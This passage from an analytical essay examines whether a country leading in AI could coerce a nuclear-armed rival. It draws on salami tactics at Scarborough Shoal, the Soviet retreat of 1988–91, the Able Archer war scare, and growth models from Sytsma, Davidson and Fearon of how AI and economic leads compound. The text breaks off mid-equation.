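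The ship supports advice that Altman gave in slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company. He argued that a clear declaration isn't enough to deter faits accomplis and that tripwires often work best, although placing one can itself be a provocation. The marines serve as a tripwire because an attacker can't take the shoal without removing them, which would probably mean killing some of them.

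In August 2025 a Chinese warship hit a Chinese coastguard vessel while both were chasing a Philippine patrol boat near Scarborough Shoal. The next month China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve, which added a legal claim but no structures. The Philippines has opened nine bases to American forces, four of them since 2023, and has signed a defence pact with Japan. After more than a decade of small territorial steps, China has a much stronger military position in the South China Sea, but it also faces more American troops and missiles on the nearest large islands.

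An AI leader might hold reefs or ridges with drones instead of soldiers. That would be cheaper, but the other side would find such an outpost easier to remove, because shooting down a drone kills nobody. AI could also help defenders by detecting a new tent or road within hours. Late warning was a problem for India at Kargil, but it wasn't the problem in the Spratlys, where satellite images showed everyone the islands growing.

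### What else a leader could take in slices

A fait accompli doesn't have to involve territory. War on the Rocks cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which Gamal Abdel Nasser carried out in one move. But a fait accompli only works for things a state can take without the other side's cooperation, and many of an AI leader's likely demands would require that cooperation.

| Objective | Can the leader take it alone? | How the target could undo it |
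|---|---|---|
| Denying the rival chips | Yes, one rule at a time | Make its own, rent or smuggle |
| Access to the rival's infrastructure networks | Yes, one network at a time | Find and remove the intruders |
| Other countries' reliance on the leader's AI | With the buyers' consent | Offer them something better |
| Opening the rival's market | No | Close it again |
| Ending the rival's arms supplies to a client | No | Resume deliveries |
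| Limits on the rival's nuclear forces | No | Build more |

The objectives an AI leader can achieve alone mostly involve denying its rival something. For example, it can tighten chip rules every year without giving the rival an obvious moment to retaliate. But the rival will stop supplying arms only if its own government orders it, and that government can refuse a small demand as easily as a large one.

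Schelling gives an example of compellence through slow pressure. In June 1945 French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy and refused to leave. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The lack of supplies hurt a little more each day but never gave France a good reason to fight, and its troops withdrew. However, the French army depended entirely on those supplies, and a nuclear-armed rival will try hard not to depend so heavily on an AI leader.

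Cutting off a rival's supply in small steps is also less permanent than building an airfield on a reef, because the rival can develop its own supply. The rival can also respond to a small step as if it were a large one. Schelling suggested that a defender who can't punish every minor violation might gain from a reputation for occasionally overreacting. China did something like this in October 2025, when it answered the US affiliates rule with its broadest mineral export controls.

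## The end of the Cold War as a precedent

Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet Union made larger concessions than any other nuclear power has. It pulled its army out of Afghanistan, gave up control of Eastern Europe, accepted a united Germany in NATO, and then broke up into 15 countries. Losing the state itself is at the top of the ladder of demands, and it happened while Moscow had tens of thousands of working nuclear warheads. If Western pressure caused this, the limit that Winter-Levy and Lalwani place on coercion looks much less firm.

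| What Moscow lost | How it had held on before | What Washington wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, February 1989 | Invaded in 1979 to prop up a communist government | Soviet withdrawal |
| Communist rule in Eastern Europe, 1989 | Sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 | Looser Soviet control, more freedom |
| East Germany, October 1990 | Stationed more than 300,000 troops there | A united Germany in NATO |
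| The Baltic republics, September 1991 | Blockaded Lithuania in 1990 and killed civilians in Vilnius in 1991 | Independence, without bringing down Mikhail Gorbachev |
| The rest of the union, December 1991 | Treated it as the state itself | Until the final weeks, a reformed union |

The breakup of the Soviet Union was the West's largest gain, but it is hard to credit to Western strategy because it went against American advice. On 1 August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". Four months later more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence.

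### The directive of 1983

The other gains fit American aims better. The White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983) is a secret directive that historians usually call NSDD-75. According to the State Department, Richard Pipes, a historian on Ronald Reagan's staff, drafted it. The directive set three tasks: to contain and eventually reverse Soviet expansion, to encourage a more pluralistic system inside the Soviet Union, and to negotiate agreements based on strict reciprocity.

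The United States would build up its forces and exploit its lead in military technology. It would keep the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan expensive and reward East European governments that showed some independence from Moscow. It would press its allies to buy no more Siberian gas than they had already agreed to, and to lend to Moscow on stricter terms. It could continue to sell grain to the Soviet Union.

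The directive was cautious about results. It said there were "narrow limits" on what outsiders could do to change the Soviet system and described the policy as one "for the long haul". It did not mention German unification or the end of the Soviet state.

The United States and its allies denied technology to communist countries mainly through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they set up in 1949. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, kept common lists of goods whose sale to those countries they restricted. CoCom had no treaty, so each government enforced the lists itself, and some did so badly. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The allies also disagreed about how much trade to restrict. When Reagan tried in 1982 to stop European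 companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline, their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he gave up that November.

In Afghanistan, the United States and Saudi Arabia paid to arm the insurgents, whose weapons included Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from 1986. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war. The supplied weapons killed Soviet troops just across the Soviet border, but supplying them did not lead to a nuclear crisis.

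### An economy under strain

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in detail that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57% of its size, though many economists think this estimate is too high. Soviet growth rates fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one.

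Military spending and foreign commitments explain more of the Soviet collapse than slow growth does. A growth gap of one percentage point a year reduces a country's relative size by only about a tenth in a decade. In the early 1980s the armed forces took 15% to 20% of Soviet output, compared with about 6% in the United States. Foreign aid took another 2%. Gorbachev wrote that of 25 billion roubles spent on science, 20 billion went to military research. Moscow also sent Eastern Europe oil and raw materials that it could have sold for hard currency, and got back goods that few buyers elsewhere would have wanted.

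The oil price roughly halved in 1986, after Saudi Arabia raised production to win back customers. Oil and gas earned the Soviet Union more than half of its hard currency, which it needed to import grain. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms in 1992, put the loss at about $20 billion a year. Some former Reagan officials have said that Washington persuaded the Saudis to raise production. But the Saudis had sufficient reason of their own, because they had been cutting production for years and losing customers to other exporters.

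Brooks and Wohlforth particularly emphasize how much being cut off from world production hurt the Soviet Union. In the 1980s Western companies increasingly shared the expense of developing new technology. The number of alliances they formed in information technology and biotechnology rose from about seven a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Soviet companies had no part in this. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made 8.7 million.

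Stealing technology was a poor substitute. Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer at the time, later recalled that colleagues abroad grew frustrated because Soviet industry couldn't make use of what they stole.

Russian governments had traditionally responded to falling behind by holding down consumption and spending more on weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this had become too expensive, because the Soviet Union would have had to develop alone what its rivals were developing together. It needed foreign companies, and its leaders understood that the West would relax its restrictions only if Soviet foreign policy changed. Western economic pressure therefore came with a believable prospect of relief, which many later sanctions have lacked.

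Even some of Gorbachev's enemies accepted this account. Marshal Dmitry Yazov joined the failed coup against him in August 1991, yet later said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose the whole of NATO. His memory may be unreliable, but his statement is more credible because he had strong reason to blame the retreat on Gorbachev alone.

### What Gorbachev chose

American military spending rose by more than a third in real terms in the first half of the 1980s, but Soviet leaders had capped the growth of their own before Gorbachev took power. This timing doesn't fit a popular account in which Reagan forced the Soviet Union to spend itself to ruin in an arms race. The military share of the Soviet economy still rose, presumably because the economy was slowing.

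Gorbachev then planned an increase for 1986 to 1990, partly because he expected the arms industry to lead a recovery. He also stepped up the war in Afghanistan and sent more weapons to Soviet clients. He first responded to a stronger rival by competing harder. He changed course in earnest only around 1988, when his economic programme had clearly failed. By then the budget deficit had grown from 2.4% of GDP in 1986 to 8.8%.

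Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, seems to have had less effect than its admirers believe. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) examined official Soviet documents and found that the plan worried Moscow but did not decisively advance arms control. An earlier article, Podvig (2013), concluded that it had seriously complicated the negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed on deep nuclear cuts, but the talks failed because Reagan would not accept limits on testing the new defences.

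English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth give economic causes too much credit and the reformers around Gorbachev too little. Figures in Brooks and Wohlforth's own article partly support this objection. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy grew by 1.5% in 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell, and shrank by 12% in 1990, so the worst of the economic collapse came after Moscow had given up control of Eastern Europe. A harder leader could probably have held on for years, as North Korea's did through a famine in the 1990s.

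Domestic reform also did much to break up the Soviet Union. Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, which let nationalists in the republics campaign openly and then win a share of power. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Russia itself declared sovereignty that June, and the coup of August 1991 destroyed what remained of central authority.

Economic decline easily explains why Moscow wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but it explains much less about how far Moscow retreated or why the retreat was mostly peaceful. Both depended heavily on Gorbachev's unwillingness to use the army on a large scale, which no Western government could have counted on in 1983.

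### How a vital interest stopped being vital

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the war killed about 27 million Soviet people. For decades afterwards, Moscow treated control of Eastern Europe as essential to its survival. That belief began to weaken before Gorbachev took power. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo privately ruled out invading Poland, and the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said the quota for interventions abroad was exhausted.

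The Soviet nuclear arsenal made the change easier. No Western army was going to march on Moscow through Poland while the Soviet Union could destroy the West's cities, so a friendly government in Warsaw mattered less for defence than it had in 1945. Brooks and Wohlforth mention in a footnote that nuclear weapons gave Soviet officials a margin of safety that helped many of them accept retreat.

In Powell's auction model, if a target cuts its own stake in a dispute by nine tenths, the contest shifts as much as if defences cut the leader's losses from a nuclear war by nine tenths. The Soviet Union reduced its own stake in East Germany in a similar way. By 1990 Gorbachev no longer thought East Germany was worth fighting for, so nobody tested whether the Soviet Union would fight for it.

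Moscow negotiated over German unification but got little in return for giving up East Germany, its main gain from the Second World War. Gorbachev conceded in May 1990 that the Germans could choose their own alliance, which dismayed some of his advisers. West Germany paid 12 billion marks towards moving and housing the departing Soviet troops and lent another 3 billion without interest. This came to about $10 billion, which was useful to a country short of cash. West Germany also accepted a limit of 370,000 on the united country's armed forces, and the settlement treaty kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East.

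Part of the explanation is that Gorbachev misjudged where his policy would lead. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, he and his allies expected both military blocs to break up and the Soviet Union to remain one of two superpowers. They accepted a settlement on Western terms only as their money and options ran out between 1989 and 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth also think it is very hard to tell whether Soviet leaders changed their basic interests or only their strategy for serving them.

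Other nuclear powers have given up things they once called vital. French law treated Algeria as part of France, and about a million European settlers lived there. France tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in 1960 and accepted Algerian independence two years later, after nearly eight years of war. As in the Soviet case, the government decided that the territory was not worth what it took to keep it.

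China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse to avoid repeating it. In 2012 Xi Jinping reportedly told officials that the Soviet party fell because its convictions wavered and nobody was man enough to resist. A party that believes this will probably treat early concessions as more dangerous than economic hardship. If China led in AI, the United States might find it easier to redefine its interests, because its commitments in Asia protect allies rather than its own territory. The restraint school already urges the United States to do this.

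### The war scare of 1983

The pressure of the early 1980s also carried some risk of war. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner two months earlier, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against a matching American alert.

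In 1989, shortly before retiring, Perroots warned in a memo that this could have ended in disaster. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took the warning seriously. After more than 75 interviews, it concluded in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The report also described a KGB computer model, known as VRYAN or RYaN, that compared the strength of the two sides. The model was supposed to warn Moscow if the Soviet Union fell so far behind that striking first might be justified.

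In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders did not fear such an attack. Miles finds that most accounts of a near miss go back to one Soviet defector, Oleg Gordievsky. The KGB's warning project was still at an early stage, and a spy for East Germany inside NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use. When the Politburo met six days later, it discussed only domestic business.

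But the KGB's archives remain mostly closed, and some American evidence suggests otherwise. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, republished records that the State Department had quietly removed from its official history. Among them is the Perroots memo, which says that one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a reply, two senior CIA officials called the episode worrisome.

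Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo, which probably never considered a first strike. The memo concerns pilots and local commanders, and the danger at that level may have been real. If Perroots had recommended an alert of his own, Soviet commanders could have thought it confirmed their fears.

In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war", which is a different worry from a surprise attack. Such superiority is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues later called subnuclear dominance. When Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982, one of his first acts was to call for better relations with the West, so this fear did not push him towards war.

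### Whether the gains lasted

Germany is still united and in NATO, and most of Moscow's former allies in Eastern Europe have joined the alliance too. By that measure the West has kept its main gains for more than 30 years.

Russia's acceptance of the Cold War's outcome did not last. Its economy shrank by about two fifths in the 1990s. In 2005 Putin called the Soviet collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century. Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some scholars blame NATO's expansion. Russian leaders say it broke assurances that American and German officials gave in 1990, though no treaty contains such a promise. Other scholars blame Putin's rule and an older Russian belief that Ukraine isn't a separate nation. On either account, a later government redefined the country's interests after an earlier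 one had already done so.

The West's gains held best where NATO protected them. Russia has seized land from Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but not from any NATO member. A leader that wins concessions from a weakened nuclear rival should therefore expect to have to defend them after the rival recovers.

### What an AI leader could repeat

A country that is behind in AI might well lose confidence as Soviet officials did. Those officials could see that their country was missing a technological revolution, and their generals wanted a crash programme in microelectronics that the economy couldn't support. In relative terms, the Soviet shortage of computers was worse than China's present shortage of AI chips. The Soviet Union produced about 0.6% as many personal computers as America, while Huawei's AI chips this year should provide a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

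But China has little of the Soviet Union's internal weakness. Its economy is nearly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger after adjusting for prices. It spends perhaps 2% of its output on its armed forces and has no satellite states to support, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. If China led in AI instead, the rival under pressure would be the United States, which spends about 3% of its output on its military, also far below Soviet levels. Russia and North Korea are poorer and spend much more of their income on weapons, but they have already shown that they will accept a lot of hardship.

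Trade is also different. The Soviet Union was outside the world economy and some of its leaders wanted to get in, so the West could offer entry as a reward. China is already the world's largest exporter, and export controls threaten to take away trade it already has. That threat gives Beijing a reason to make its own chips, and its exports give it a means to retaliate. An AI leader could still offer access to its best models in return for better behaviour, but the rival would have to trust the leader not to withdraw it later.

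The Soviet retreat also took a long time. Growth slowed sharply in the mid-1970s, the Politburo was worrying about relative decline by 1980, and Gorbachev announced his first large unilateral troop cut in December 1988, about 13 years after the slowdown. An AI lead of one to three years, the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive, might end long before a rival's leaders changed their minds. Very fast AI progress could make the gap obvious sooner, but it would give those leaders less time to get used to a smaller role.

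Above all, Soviet leaders retreated while their nuclear deterrent was secure. If an AI leader's sensors and missile defences made a rival doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the rival would have more reason to hold on to its buffer zones, allies and disputed territory.

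## Whether economic and technological gains compound: two growth models

The Soviet economy fell behind gradually, but an AI leader could pull away much faster if each gain helped it make the next. Two papers use growth models to examine when that would happen. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower whose AI can do any job a human can. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether one country could end up producing almost everything.

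Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma says this is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and the model contains no nuclear weapons, allies or third countries. The model can therefore help show whether gains compound, but not whether they would let the leader coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

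### Three gaps and what moves them

The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*). Technology means how good the AI is, deployment means how much of it the economy uses, and hardware means the chips, data centres and power to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Zero means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

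d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*_x *x* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*_z *z* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*_h *h*

The first term in each equation represents a temporary head start. The *λ* terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative *λ* means the follower catches up, for example by copying, while a positive *λ*_x means better AI helps build better AI. The *β* term represents learning from use. It depends on the smaller of *z* and *h* because developers can learn from using AI only if they have the hardware to run it.

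Better AI also spreads further through the economy (*ρ*), but deployment slows when there isn't enough hardware to support it (*τ*). The richer side buys more hardware (*μ*). The income gap, *y*, equals *x* + *z* if investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
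| *λ*_x | Growth or decay of the technology gap by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*_z | Decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*_h | Decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | Extra deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | Extra hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
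| *η* | Productivity of AI workers compared with humans | 1 to 16 |
| *δ* | Yearly depreciation of ordinary capital | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| *α* | Capital's share of income | Fixed at 0.3 |

Sytsma bases the range for the deployment gap's decay on how quickly people took up smartphones, and the range for the hardware gap's decay on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no comparable evidence for *β* and *ρ*, so their ranges run from no feedback to very strong feedback.

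The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment follows productivity.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | Gaps grow if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than they decay | Gaps grow if income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Slow investment** | The same test applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and technology can still reinforce each other, with delays |

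### When a lead grows by itself

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head start is over. The technology and deployment gaps then shrink if

*λ*_x + *λ*_z < 0 and *λ*_x *λ*_z > *βρ*.

If both gaps decay by themselves, the first condition always holds, and the outcome depends on whether the product of the two decay rates exceeds the product of the two feedbacks.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, both gaps decay at 0.2 a year and both feedbacks are 0.9. The gaps grow because the product of the feedbacks, 0.81, exceeds the product of the decay rates, 0.04. When the two gaps are equal, each gains 0.9 of its size a year and loses 0.2, for net growth of 0.7. A leader that began 10% ahead in both would have a hundred times the follower's income in about four and a half years.

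In the "scaling wall" example, both gaps decay at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the decay rates (0.0625). The slowest-fading part of the lead shrinks at a rate of about 0.18 a year, halving in roughly four years.

The flywheel can work without AI that improves itself. But if AI improves itself fast enough to outweigh copying, *λ*_x is positive and the second condition fails whatever the feedbacks are.

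### What scarce hardware changes

The flywheel would run short of hardware almost at once. Even if the leader spent heavily, its hardware gap would be only about a fifth of its deployment gap. Growth would then depend on a slower loop in which income buys hardware, hardware runs more AI, and running more AI improves the technology. With fast investment and decaying gaps, the lead grows if

*βμ* > *λ*_x (*λ*_h + *μ*).

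With the flywheel's other values unchanged, a hardware decay of 0.2 and *μ* at 0.1, the gaps grow at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7, so they double every four and a half years instead of every year.

Even this slower growth requires enormous spending. A *μ* of 0.1 means putting about 10% of GDP into AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. The bottom of the range, 0.003, reflects late 2025, when global spending on cloud infrastructure was running at an annual rate of about $410 billion, a few tenths of a per cent of world output. At that level the flywheel's lead would shrink once hardware became scarce. The break-even point in this example is about 3.6% of GDP.

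Scarce hardware slows the leader but can also protect it. If the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's and the leader spends a tenth of it on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma drew 4,000 random combinations of these parameters and simulated 20 years for each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The main measure was whether the leader reached a hundred times the follower's income. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

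Between 39% and 62% of the runs reached that level, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About a fifth converged. The rest were technically diverging, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

These percentages are shares of combinations drawn evenly from ranges that Sytsma chose, not probabilities, and different ranges would change them. The range for *λ*_x, which matters most, runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws assume self-improving AI from the start. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5%. For a reader who doubts that self-improvement will outpace copying, the 5% figure is the more relevant one, though it too depends on guesses about the feedbacks.

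The upper limit of 0.50 assumes, among other things, that AI makes software progress four times as fast and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

Of the 82 runs without self-improving AI, 80 reached a hundredfold gap through spending on hardware and two through the flywheel. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach that gap of 14.5 years for these runs and about 10 for those with self-improving AI, some of which took only three.

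Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its learning. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Follower's policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
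| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | Under 1% | 10% |
| Strong containment | Under 1% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points and, at a fivefold gap, was three times as effective as weak denial. These other runs also poorly fit the definition of a decisive economic advantage, since the follower could usually still prevent the outcome.

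A follower with a fifth of the leader's income probably couldn't impose strong denial. It would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, as China does with some rare earths. The simulations also leave out what the policy would cost the follower and how the leader would retaliate.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson starts from the idea that advanced AI could make growth accelerate, because a country could use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce still more output. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of world output and the other 40%, and they don't trade or copy each other. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share of world output has risen to 86%.

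A country with less than half of world output can't do this alone, because the others can trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and more than half together with its allies. Davidson thinks either the United States or China might pass half alone if it led in AI. An AI leader that is still below half may therefore gain more by bringing third countries into its bloc than by winning a concession from its rival.

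Davidson's main doubt concerns diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American AI companies would also want to sell to firms abroad, which have most of the world's factories and workers. A German manufacturer, for example, might use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales that make American companies richer.

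In 2026, Washington briefly cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer, including Americans, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that rivals can also get technology a leader won't sell by training on the outputs of its models or stealing the models themselves. AI companies generally rate two or three on a five-level security scale, and keeping out the best-equipped states requires level five. They also expect catching up to be easier than leading, although they say AI-designed algorithms could change this.

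The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that copying may be too slow to matter. If AI makes the leader progress at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers abroad would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems do most of the secret research. Davidson answers that followers will have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, and that it should speed up copying as well as invention.

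Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the leader is far ahead in AI and refuses to sell its best version. If progress runs at twice the normal speed, a six-month lead is worth only a year of normal progress, and ordinary diffusion could still close it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and separates that lag from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower that copies quickly could catch a stationary leader in less time than the lag, but never catch one that keeps accelerating.

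### Better AI and more output

Sytsma's least realistic assumption about present-day AI is that it can fully replace human labour. If it can, a country can keep raising output by adding AI workers, but if people still have to check the results or operate the factory, adding more AI soon raises output much less.

Software offers a good test because programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared AI users with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180%, but projects worked on rose by only 50% and software releases by only 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

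The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and below 1, each is of limited use without the other. The elasticity is infinite in Sytsma's main model. Sytsma's appendix allows for imperfect substitution and finds that the drag from scarce human labour disappears as AI use grows, but with an elasticity below 1, the drag gets worse as AI use grows.

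Suppose the follower's AI can do as much work as its people, and the leader has the same number of people but 100 times as much AI. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, the leader has about 50 times as much effective labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the formula in Sytsma's appendix gives the leader only 26% more, and even unlimited AI would barely raise that figure.

The estimate comes from one industry and from tools available by early 2026, and Demirer and colleagues warn that it may not apply elsewhere. It could change quickly if AI took over reviewing and releasing software as well as writing it. Sytsma deliberately models AI that can do every job, so we can infer little from the estimate about how such AI would affect growth. The estimate does suggest that a lead in today's models is a poor measure of a lead in output.

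Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also report a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This is some evidence against rapid self-improvement, although researchers can check much AI research by running the code, which may make it easier to automate than writing a good paper.

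Economic gains from AI that haven't appeared yet may still come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that weak economic effects could reflect either slow adoption or the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains appear. Growth over the next few years should help show which explanation is right.

If organisations are the bottleneck, the country with the best models may not gain the most from them. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries used its AI more. Use was 4.6 times what population alone would predict in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so these figures are weak evidence about the American lead over China. China could trail in models and still lead in deployment if its factories and local governments adopted AI faster.

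### Which gains from pressure would compound

In Sytsma's model, the size of a gain matters less than whether the gaps were already growing. A one-off concession fades if they were shrinking, and in the scaling-wall example half of it is gone in about four years. If the gaps were growing, the concession only brings the same outcome sooner. Widening every gap by 10% brings it about seven months sooner when the gaps grow at 0.15 a year, and seven weeks sooner when they grow at 0.7.

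Pressure that changes the rates themselves could do much more. Suppose both feedbacks are 0.2 and both gaps decay at 0.25 a year, so the leader's advantage shrinks by 5% a year. If the leader halves the decay of the technology gap by stopping rivals from copying its models, its advantage grows instead, but only by about 2% a year. At that rate it would take about 30 years to double.

| Gain from pressure | What it changes in the model | Does it compound? |
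|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips for the rival | Hardware, and learning from deployment | Yes, until the rival makes, rents or smuggles enough |
| More foreign customers for the leader's AI | Deployment, income and data | Yes, unless the customers' countries copy the technology |
| Access to the rival's own market | The same | Possibly, but it also helps the rival to copy |
| Access to foreign data | Learning from deployment | Yes, if the data improve the models |
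| A cap on the rival's AI programme | All three gaps | Yes, while the cap holds |
| Sanctions on the rival's other trade | Income | Weakly |
| Patent royalties | Income | Barely |
| An end to arms supplies, or a disputed reef | None | No |

Chips look like the strongest case because they affect both learning and deployment. But China's AI models have stayed within months of the American frontier despite a very large shortage of computing power. In the growth model, this means that either learning from deployment is still weak or diffusion is strong. A feedback loop could still form if running huge numbers of AI agents becomes the main way to improve AI.

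Ordinary sanctions have little effect in this model. Cutting the rival's income by 4% widens the hardware gap by only about 0.4% a year, even at the highest value of *μ*. Sanctions would matter more if they stopped the rival from buying chips, which is a separate effect from reducing its income.

The effect of forcing open a rival's market is harder to judge. If Chinese hospitals and factories used American AI, American companies would gain revenue and perhaps data, but Chinese engineers could study the systems and train their own models on the outputs. The reverse would hold if China led. A leader that wants its advantage to compound may therefore prefer to sell to countries that can't easily copy its technology and to keep its best systems away from its rival.

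A cap on the rival's AI programme would limit the rival's gains the most, because it would hold back technology, deployment and hardware together. The more strongly the rival believes that those gains compound, the more reason it has to refuse the cap.

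## When a rival would act before the gains add up

Each concession an AI leader wins may be too small to fight over, but together they could leave a rival unable to protect what it would fight for. A rival that expects this has a reason to act early, while it is still strong. RAND's simulations also favoured early action against self-improving AI. Whether the rival would act depends on how fast it is falling behind and what it would lose by attacking.

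### Giving way without a war

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models the problem with two states dividing territory. In each period the leader proposes a new division, and the follower either accepts it or starts a war that one side wins outright. The leader's chance of winning rises with the territory it already holds, so every concession also weakens the follower in the next round.

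In the model, salami tactics can work even against a follower that foresees every demand, as long as the chance of winning a war changes smoothly with the territory each side holds. The leader keeps each demand just small enough that fighting would be no better for the follower than giving way, so the follower doesn't fight at once.

If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the leader can take a slice each year of

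*s* = *c*(1 − *δ*)²,

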